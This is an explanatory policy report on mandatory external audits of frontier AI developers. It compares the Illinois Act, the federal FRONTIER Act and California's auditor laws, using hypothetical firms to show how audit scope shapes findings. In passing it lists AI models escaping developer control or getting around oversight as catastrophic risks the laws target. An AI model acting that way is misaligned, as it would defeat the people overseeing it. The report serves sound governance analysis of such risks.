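# Who sets the scope of mandatory external audits of frontier AI developers

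## What an audit's scope is and which laws require audits

In an external audit of an artificial intelligence company, an outside body examines the company against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. This report concerns audits of frontier AI developers, the few firms that train the largest general-purpose models. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the first American law that requires these firms to undergo audits, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require such audits nationwide.

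An audit's scope is the parts of the organisation, the risks and the period it covers, and how deeply it examines them. The auditor's conclusion applies only within that scope, so whoever sets the scope has a good deal of influence over the conclusion, often before the auditor starts work.

People in this field use "audit" loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal in favour of such audits, distinguishes between these terms. It defines an evaluation as measuring or characterising some property of a model, system or organisation, and verification as confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used.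 An audit may draw on both, but its purpose is to provide assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For example, a model evaluation might show that a model gave useful answers to three of 100 dangerous requests. If the company had promised not to release any model that answers more than two, an auditor could use that result to find that the company broke its promise by releasing the model.

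In an internal audit, a company's own staff do the work. They can see nearly everything, which outsiders cannot, but they answer to the management whose decisions they are checking. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their reviews or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Hiring an outsider does not solve this by itself. The same paper also finds that where outside assessors work with non-public information today, developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

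Audit criteria are the rules, standards or promises against which an auditor judges what it finds. Under the American laws, many of these criteria come from the developer's frontier AI framework, its published set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly listed ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides what its framework says about each topic, so two firms under the same law can face quite different criteria.

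### The five choices inside a scope

Suppose a developer called Larkspur released a model to the public on 1 March, and its engineers have made heavy use of a stronger, unreleased model since January. In its framework, Larkspur promises to test each model before release or wide internal use by giving it 100 expert-written requests for help with biological weapons, and to go ahead only if the model gives a useful answer to two or fewer. Larkspur also promises to run a similar test for cyberattacks and to repeat both tests after every substantial update.

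An auditor reads Larkspur's own test record to assess the released model's biological risk against the framework as of 1 March. The record shows one useful answer in 100, so Larkspur passes. Real audit reports are worded less bluntly. In Illinois, for example, the auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". The examples that follow each change one of the five choices in this audit and keep the other four fixed.

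An audit can examine a model, a system or a company. A model is the trained network. A system is the model plus the software, filters and tools around it, and a company is all of that plus its hardware, its security and the people who decide what to release. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests a part and draws a conclusion about the whole, and they point out that a model can do harm even if it is never released outside the company. An auditor who examines the whole company finds that Larkspur put its stronger model into wide internal use in January with no biological test, so Larkspur fails. Auditing a system instead of a model can also change the result, because a filter may block answers that the model alone would give.

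The choice of risks comes next, and here the statutes are much narrower than the research proposals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. The Illinois law concerns catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

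- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or the user.

A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in thousands of separate conversations would do terrible damage but fall outside the definition. Suppose Larkspur's auditor examines cyberattacks instead of biological weapons. Larkspur fails the audit because its staff never ran the cyberattack test before the March release. If the auditor had examined addiction, Larkspur could not have failed, because its framework makes no commitments about addiction.

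An audit's result therefore depends heavily on its criteria. If an industry standard allowed no useful answers, Larkspur's single useful answer would breach the standard but satisfy the framework. Conversely, if a firm promised zero useful answers under a standard that allowed two, and its model gave one, the firm would break its own promise but meet the standard. A compliance audit examines whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. An adequacy review examines whether following the framework would reduce the risk enough.

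The period an audit covers is easy to confuse with how often audits happen. An annual audit may cover the full twelve months or a single day. The Illinois law requires an audit every year but does not list the period covered among the things the report must state. The federal bill requires this in its reports on the very largest developers. The period matters because AI systems change often. Brundage and colleagues think that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a release or a serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Larkspur updated its public model substantially in June and did not repeat the biological test, so it fails an audit that covers the whole year.

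The last choice is depth, or how much the auditor takes on trust. Suppose the auditor reruns the 100 biological requests and gets six useful answers. Larkspur would then fail the test it passed at the start, because its staff had been counting partial answers as refusals.

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for audits, the AI Assurance Levels, which runs from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system and relies heavily on what the company provides. They consider it the peak of current practice. AAL-2 uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and gives a fuller view of risk across the company. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the developer. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible as of January 2026. The scale is useful, but higher levels widen the object of the audit and the range of risks as well as adding depth,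 so a reader who knows only the level still needs the scope written out.

Larkspur did the same things in all six audits. A law requiring the widest and deepest audit in every case would be expensive, because cost rises with assurance, and would give auditors access to much that is legitimately secret. Brundage and colleagues argue that one uniform standard would either weaken audits where they must be strongest or make them infeasible where a lighter check would be enough. Someone therefore has to decide how wide and deep each audit should be.

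### Who can make the choices

A legislature can decide which firms the law covers, which risks count, how often audits take place and what kind of criteria apply. A regulator can fill in the details by rule. Under the federal bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for frameworks and for the outside assessments of the largest firms.

The developer has more influence over the scope of its audit than one might expect. It writes the framework, which determines many of the audit criteria. It may also impose security protocols, such as requiring the auditor to read documents only on the premises or banning note-taking, and these directly affect how thorough the audit can be. Where no law applies, the developer and an evaluator set the whole scope by contract.

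Auditors choose methods and samples, but Brundage and colleagues want them to have more freedom, including to define their own metrics and adjust the scope as problems emerge. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to verify AI developers, can have more power than an ordinary auditor. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an applicant for a licence would submit its own plan of benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary's approval. Once licensed, it would decide how often to report, subject to a minimum.

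The public has a small role under current law. An Illinois resident can report a safety incident to the state and read a redacted audit report, but has no formal say in what the next auditor examines.

In Illinois, the legislature set the audit's subject (compliance with one section of the Act), the kind of risk and the yearly schedule. The developer writes the framework. The auditor chooses the methods, within generally accepted auditing standards. The state's emergency management agency receives a copy of the report, but the audit clause gives it no power over what the report covers.

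### The laws as they stand in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois built their laws on one template. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, identifies the template's parts as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, gives a similar description of the California original, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the power to check it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that only Illinois has added an outside auditor to this template.

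StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two more bills in September 2026, creating a framework for auditors. The new laws regulate who may conduct an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that they do not require any developer to have one, although an audit may help a company limit its legal liability. Auditors must register from January 2029, and those that want a government credential can apply to become IVOs. An executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. California's older law requires developers to publish a framework, and has been in force since January 2026 according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act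 Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The law firms disagree about New York's law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that it sets a threshold of 100 casualties and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Davis Wright Tremaine, working from the amended act, describes its definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to Illinois's. The higher figures probably come from the version before it was amended, so the table below follows Davis Wright Tremaine.

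EU rules cover more models than American rules do. Their computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes audit mandates, states that providers under the EU's Code of Practice may choose internal rather than external assessment. This claim deserves some caution because it is a lobby group's one-line summary of a detailed code.

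| Regime | Status | Who is covered | Is an external audit compulsory? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Yes, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a firm first qualifies, whichever is later | Yearly |
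| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Same thresholds for the framework duty | No | – |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration from 1 January 2029 | Auditors | No | – |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In force 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as Illinois | No | – |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill, not enacted | Over 10²⁶ operations; over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Would be: compliance audit | Yearly |
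| Federal FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill, not enacted | As above, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending | Would be: adequacy review by a licensed IVO, on top of the compliance audit | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Providers of general-purpose models; threshold of 10²⁵ operations | No general duty, on CCIA's account | – |

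Few firms meet the American thresholds so far. Mondaq's Illinois article counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations in 2026, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The federal entries are the least secure. LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026, with no further action as of September. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), a report on another bill, mentions that a new Congress takes office in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse at that point, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it has not passed by then.

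The federal bill could also affect the audit requirement in Illinois. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Illinois law allows a developer to comply by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, so the yearly state audit would remain unless Congress expressly overrode it.

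## Auditing compliance with the developer's own safety framework

The Illinois audit covers Section 10 of the Act, most of which concerns the developer's frontier AI framework. From 1 January 2028 a large frontier developer must publish a framework, put it into practice and comply with it. Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

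1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
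6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a thief would need to copy one;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

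The auditor also checks compliance with other duties in Section 10. The developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The Act requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section". The auditor therefore need not check whistleblower protection or the duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours, which are in other sections. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, which is broader than the statutory wording, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of the framework requirements, which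 is slightly narrower.

The Act leaves incident reporting out of its own audits but accepts a federal standard as a substitute only if the federal audits cover it. Illinois therefore appears to require more of a federal audit than of its own. An Illinois auditor can still examine some of the developer's incident handling, because the framework has to describe how the developer responds to incidents.

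### What the auditor sees and reports

Each year the developer must hire a competent third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The auditor can therefore check parts of the framework that the developer may have hidden from the public, perhaps including a threshold.

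However, the developer can restrict the auditor by imposing security protocols, such as a ban on copying. The Act allows these protocols only for purposes such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It has no procedure for settling disputes over whether a protocol has prevented a proper audit.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any "material deviations" and give any recommendations for improvement, though the Act does not require the next auditor to follow these up. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and disclose the auditor's methodology, the nature of the information reviewed, the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

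The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer from the previous section, ran its promised cyberattack test two weeks after releasing a model, and the model passed. One auditor could call the delay a material deviation because the public used an untested model for two weeks, while another could consider it too small to report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit.

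The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The agency and the Attorney General can ask for the report, but the same redactions apply. Legislators exempted any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so they evidently expected it to obtain some, perhaps through litigation. Without an unredacted copy, the Attorney General, who alone can sue under the Act, may have to decide whether to sue a developer based on a report that the developer has redacted.

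### Two developers, two standards

The audit's scope therefore depends on both the topics the legislature chose and the promises the developer makes on each. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds, but doesn't set the thresholds.

Larkspur, as before, allows its model to give useful answers to at most two of its 100 biological requests. A second developer, Harrow, uses the same requests but allows up to 30. Larkspur's model gives one useful answer and Harrow's gives 28. Both firms run the test on time, record the results honestly and release their models. Both have complied with their own frameworks, and the conclusions of their audit reports could be identical.

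Suppose Larkspur's next model gives three dangerous answers and Larkspur releases it anyway. Larkspur would then have violated its own framework, and the Act allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Harrow released a model that gave more than nine times as many dangerous answers, but it did not violate its own framework. An investor who compared only the two audit results would think Harrow was the safer company.

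A vague framework is even harder to breach. If a developer promised only to "consider biological risk carefully before release", an auditor could confirm little more than that a meeting took place and that the minutes mention biology.

Three other parts of Section 10 limit what a developer can gain from weak promises. One is the assessment of internal controls, which are the company's arrangements for making sure people follow its rules. Even if the framework promises very little, the auditor must examine whether the developer has made senior people responsible and given them real power. If Harrow's head of safety could not delay a launch, the auditor should report it. But the Act sets no pass mark for internal controls, so the main consequence would be a critical paragraph, which Harrow might try to redact.

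The ban on misleading statements restricts what Harrow can say about its model. Harrow may keep its limit of 30, but if it advertises that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor can report the advertisement as a deviation from Section 10. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but Harrow would find that defence hard to make because its own tests recorded 28 useful answers.

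Developers must also justify changes to their frameworks. Suppose Larkspur's managers see a model give 12 useful answers and raise the limit from two to 15 so that they can release it. They must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This is a deterrent, because both limits would be public unless Larkspur had redacted them. But the model could be on sale for weeks before anyone outside learned of the change, and the Act does not require the justification to be good. Harrow would have no change to justify, since its limit was loose from the start.

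### Where the audit clause came from

The Illinois clause has a predecessor in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. It would have required an annual independent audit from January 2026, two years earlier than the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, the auditor would have had to assess compliance, report instances of noncompliance and make recommendations. The Attorney General could have seen the unredacted report on request.

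SB 1047 was also much stricter about the document the developer had to write, then called a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked as planned, would satisfy a legal duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed them. Under those rules, Harrow could have kept every promise and still broken the law, because a limit of 30 might not amount to reasonable care.

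Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in the same committee's analysis *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, but wanted rules that were based on evidence of where AI capabilities were heading and could "keep pace with the technology itself".

The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53, which asked developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but set no particular standards for doing so. In July the committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added an annual audit of whether developers followed their own protocols. It delayed the first audits until 2030 to give what it called a nascent industry of AI auditors time to grow. The auditor would also have had to identify promises that were too unclear to check. Bauer-Kahan said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech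 Opposition* (2025) that developers would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them.

The audit requirement lasted about seven weeks. The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists amendments on 17 July and on 2 and 5 September, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a later analysis that legislators dropped the audits "to address opposition concerns". New York's RAISE Act also lost the outside audit that early versions had included.

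Illinois legislators revived the audit in May 2026. Their ten framework topics closely follow the list in California's enacted SB 53, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). SB 53 is a disclosure law, which requires developers to describe what they do but sets no minimum standard for it. Illinois therefore has an annual audit like the one in SB 1047, but does not require the protocol to be protective enough or clear enough to check, as SB 1047 did.

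The Illinois audit clause also changed quickly. The sponsor filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 11 May and a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with the final audit clause, on 19 May.

| | Draft of 11 May | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest audits | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| How the auditor must work | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
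| Auditor's competence | No requirement | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts |
| Failures the report must include | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
| Methodology in the report | No requirement | Required |
| Security protocols on the auditor | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Redactions when the state asks for the report | Only where federal law requires | Also for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |

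The later version requires a better-qualified auditor and more openness about methods, but the report may leave out smaller breaches and the state may see less of it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it without further amendment by 110 to 0 on 27 May.

### Is the audit circular?

The best argument for this design is that legislators do not have to write technical limits into law. The right limit on useful answers in Larkspur's test depends on how hard the requests are, what a person could find online anyway and which safeguards surround the model. All of these can change within months, and a developer can revise its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The design also makes audits more predictable for the developer, because it wrote most of the criteria.

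Cooley describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Such a demonstration is useful even when the company's promises are modest. A company may publish a good policy and then ignore it when a launch is running late, and disclosure alone would not reveal this.

As a test of safety, the audit is circular, because the developer sets the standard and then gets credit for meeting it. Harrow's clean report shows that Harrow kept its promises, but it is almost no evidence of whether a limit of 30 is acceptable. The audit still checks whether the developer's staff ran the promised test on the right model, before the release, and counted the answers honestly, which the developer cannot settle through the wording of its framework.

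A more serious problem is that the audit gives developers an incentive to make vaguer commitments. Because a developer cannot breach a promise it never made, a lawyer reviewing Larkspur's framework has a reason to replace "two useful answers" with "an acceptable level of risk". The risk of litigation is probably a stronger reason than the fine. Every firm that the audit covers has revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Litigation could cost far more, and Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and "roadmaps" for regulators.

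Defenders of the design can reply that frameworks are public. California already requires the largest developers to publish theirs, so customers, journalists and rival firms could notice if a developer made its framework much vaguer just before the first Illinois audits. It is hard to predict how much this scrutiny would deter developers, because it depends on people reading long technical documents and caring about the changes.

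Legislators could reduce the circularity in two ways without fixing technical limits in law. They could require an adequacy review, as the federal bill would for the very largest developers, or they could adopt SB 1047's rule that a developer must state its promises objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check them. Restoring that rule in Illinois would not make Harrow lower its limit, but it would stop a developer from escaping the audit by making vague promises. It seems the easier of the two, since legislators would not have to choose a single threshold.

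### Do auditing standards exist?

The trade association NetChoice makes a different objection, that nobody could carry out the required audits. In her testimony for NetChoice to an Illinois House committee, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) said that frontier AI safety had no accepted auditing standards, no defined method and no system for certifying auditors. She argued that companies would have to "hire non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. She asked the committee to delete the audit requirement, or to commission a study first and delay any audits until the necessary foundations existed. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 0 on 26 May, the date on her testimony. NetChoice (2026) repeated the objection in a letter asking the governor for a veto.

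Some of the testimony does not apply to the law Illinois enacted. Bos objects to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of child safety risk, but the Act contains neither. Her complaint that nobody has defined "meaningful" human oversight is stronger, because the Act uses that phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk.

Bos's main objection combines two separate issues, audit criteria and auditing standards. The Act does supply criteria, through Section 10 and the developer's framework. Auditing standards govern how the auditor checks, including how many records to sample, how much evidence is enough and when a deviation counts as material. Financial auditing has an established body of such rules, known as "generally accepted auditing standards", and Bos is right that frontier AI safety has nothing comparable. That phrase had only recently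 been added to the bill when she objected to it, as the draft of 11 May mentioned only best practices.

The California committee accepted a version of the objection when it delayed the SB 53 audits until 2030. The Illinois bill gives the industry until 2028 to prepare, but Bos argues that this time will not help because the bill creates no process for developing standards or certifying auditors.

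California's newer laws may partly fill this gap. An analysis of SB 813 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a state agency that would publish safety standards. Under the bill text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, auditors would have to file their procedures in enough detail for a third party to judge them against "widely recognized industry standards". This requirement depends on such standards coming to exist, so it postpones the problem as much as it solves it. California also will not start registering auditors until January 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits, unless the governor's executive order brings the date forward.

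It is also unclear who would develop auditing standards if no one had to commission an audit, and a study in 2027 might find the same gap that Bos found in 2026. The Illinois requirement gives auditors paying clients and makes them disclose their methods, so later auditors and standards bodies will have examples to compare.

Even without standards, an auditor can tell from the release date and the test log that Larkspur skipped its cyberattack test. The lack of standards matters more when the auditor must judge whether a safeguard works or whether a safety team has real power, which is much harder to do consistently. Precise promises therefore make the audit easier to carry out as well as harder to evade.

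NetChoice's warning about penalties also has some merit, because Section 10 makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a competent auditor in 2028. Such a firm would have to rely on the Attorney General's restraint.

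## Reviewing whether the framework is good enough

Harrow's limit of 30 dangerous answers would pass any audit that only compares a developer's conduct with its promises. Only someone with the authority to judge whether the framework is good enough could challenge the limit itself. The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give that authority to licensed private verifiers (IVOs), though only for very large developers.

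### The federal test for acceptable risk

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

One natural way to apply this definition is to multiply the probability of a disaster by its magnitude. Suppose Larkspur's new model should bring $40 billion of benefits a year and has a one in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Suppose a $5 million filter would halve the chance of disaster. Larkspur would be reckless not to install it, but the definition doesn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The definition also sets no limit on risk. If the expected benefits rose to $400 billion a year, the model could pass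 with a one in 100 yearly chance of the same disaster.

But the bill does not require the verifier to do this calculation. A verifier could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or put a very high price on each death. The definition does not specify who forecasts the benefits or whether the developer's own profits count. It is also lopsided because it counts every kind of benefit but only catastrophic risks.

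### Who decides the scope at each step

Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The requirements would have to address each of the nine topics that the bill lists for a framework, which are much like the ten in Illinois. The bill does not specify whether the requirements could include an actual limit, such as a maximum of ten useful answers in Harrow's test. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-lead, calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", so a developer might well challenge such a limit in court.

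Every large developer would then need a yearly compliance audit. The clause is close to the Illinois one, but the federal auditor would check only whether the developer followed its framework, while the Illinois auditor also checks transparency reports and misleading statements. The federal clause does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework meets the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, which leaves that question to the government.

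The government would probably see more than it does in Illinois, because a developer that redacts a publication must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But another clause gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted audit report, so the drafters still need to reconcile the two clauses.

Very large developers must also hire an IVO for the adequacy review. The review covers the framework, the company's governance, and how the company monitors risk and deals with the risks it detects, including those from models it uses only in-house. The IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose security protocols, but must tailor them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its scope or access in its report, which Illinois does not expressly require of its auditors.

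The adequacy review also avoids a problem NetChoice raised in Illinois, that developers could be required to hire auditors who don't exist. A developer's duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work, or 90 days after the developer qualifies as very large, whichever is later. Developers therefore don't have to hire an IVO if none has been licensed. The federal compliance audit has no such condition.

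| Decision | Who makes it under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| What counts as acceptable mitigation | Congress, in general terms; the IVO applies them |
| Topics in the framework | Congress |
| Minimum content of the framework | Under Secretary, by rule |
| Thresholds and safeguards | Developer, subject to those rules |
| Subject of the compliance audit | Congress, with the developer's framework as the criteria |
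| Subject of the adequacy review | Congress |
| Methods of the adequacy review | IVO, in a plan the Under Secretary approves and subject to minimum requirements |
| Timing of the adequacy review | IVO, at least every six months; the Under Secretary can order extra assessments |
| Security restrictions on the reviewer | Developer, within limits |

### Getting and losing a licence

The government has most control over scope when it licenses an IVO. An applicant must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary can license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation in the models the applicant assesses. The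 IVO therefore proposes how deeply it will test, and the Under Secretary can veto the proposal.

The Under Secretary must revoke the licence after finding any of several problems, including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence, or methods that new technology has made obsolete.

An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. It has a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure occurred because the developer didn't carry out that fix. This rewards an IVO for finding and recording problems. It may also reward overcaution, since an IVO can protect itself with a long list of recommendations that takes little effort to write but is expensive for the developer to carry out.

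### What follows a bad review

Suppose Harrow qualifies as a very large developer and its IVO concludes that a limit of 30 is far too high. The IVO sends its report to Harrow and the Under Secretary at the same time. Harrow has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Harrow must send the Under Secretary the results of this exchange and publish a summary with a redacted copy of the report.

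The bill does not clearly require Harrow to then lower its limit. Its penalties, up to $1 million a day for each violation, apply to duties such as hiring an IVO, giving it access and answering its report, but not to a failure to reach acceptable mitigation. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, and it is unclear whether it would let the Under Secretary compel a developer.

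The bill is much tougher when the danger is imminent. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Harrow's loose limit might never count as an imminent risk, in which case the main pressure on Harrow would come from publicity and the Under Secretary's disapproval.

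### From discussion draft to bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes the changes. The draft ran to nearly 300 pages and would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. The sponsors then cut the package down to frontier safety, narrowed the override and reserved the closest scrutiny for the largest developers. They also dropped the draft's role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, and the $100 million a year it would have received.

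The remaining override would still cover external audits. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. King takes this to mean new state laws, but Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. A court might have to decide what "new" means, but the sponsors evidently want to displace the Illinois audit requirement, regardless of what Illinois law says about equivalent federal standards.

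Some developers would then face less auditing than before. For example, a firm with a frontier model and $600 million in yearly revenue needs an audit in Illinois. If it had spent only $900 million on AI over three years, it would fall below the federal threshold and would not need one.

King, although a supporter, objects to the thresholds too. A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as very large, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion and avoid the adequacy review because it has no product to sell yet. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms meant that dangerous models could be trained with less computing power. King would let either test trigger the review and allow the computing threshold to be lowered as well as raised.

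LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, an unusually even split, but the bill was still in committee in September.

### California's voluntary version

California's legislators considered several proposals for who should decide how much risk is acceptable, but enacted none of them. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have had its own plan for ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk". A certified developer would have gained a defence against injury claims. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

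By June 2026 the bill gave this judgement to a public body instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version, describes a seven-member commission with seats for industry, academia, workers and civil society. The commission would have written advanced safety standards, including criteria for whether a model's risk was appropriate given its purpose, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm.

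The enacted law has no commission. The state's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies as an IVO, based on factors such as expertise and independence, but it does not publish a standard for how safe a model must be, so auditors in Illinois will not be able to borrow one. Applicants must submit their benchmarks and methods, as under the federal bill, but the agency does not have to find that these would keep models acceptably safe.

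Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law, which makes it a compliance audit. The law leaves the scope to the auditor and the client, but requires the auditor to write it down. The report must include:

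- the scope and objectives;
- the results and the evidence for them;
- where appropriate, measures that would address each deficiency;
- whether the client followed its own internal safety standards, where these fall within the scope;
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access.

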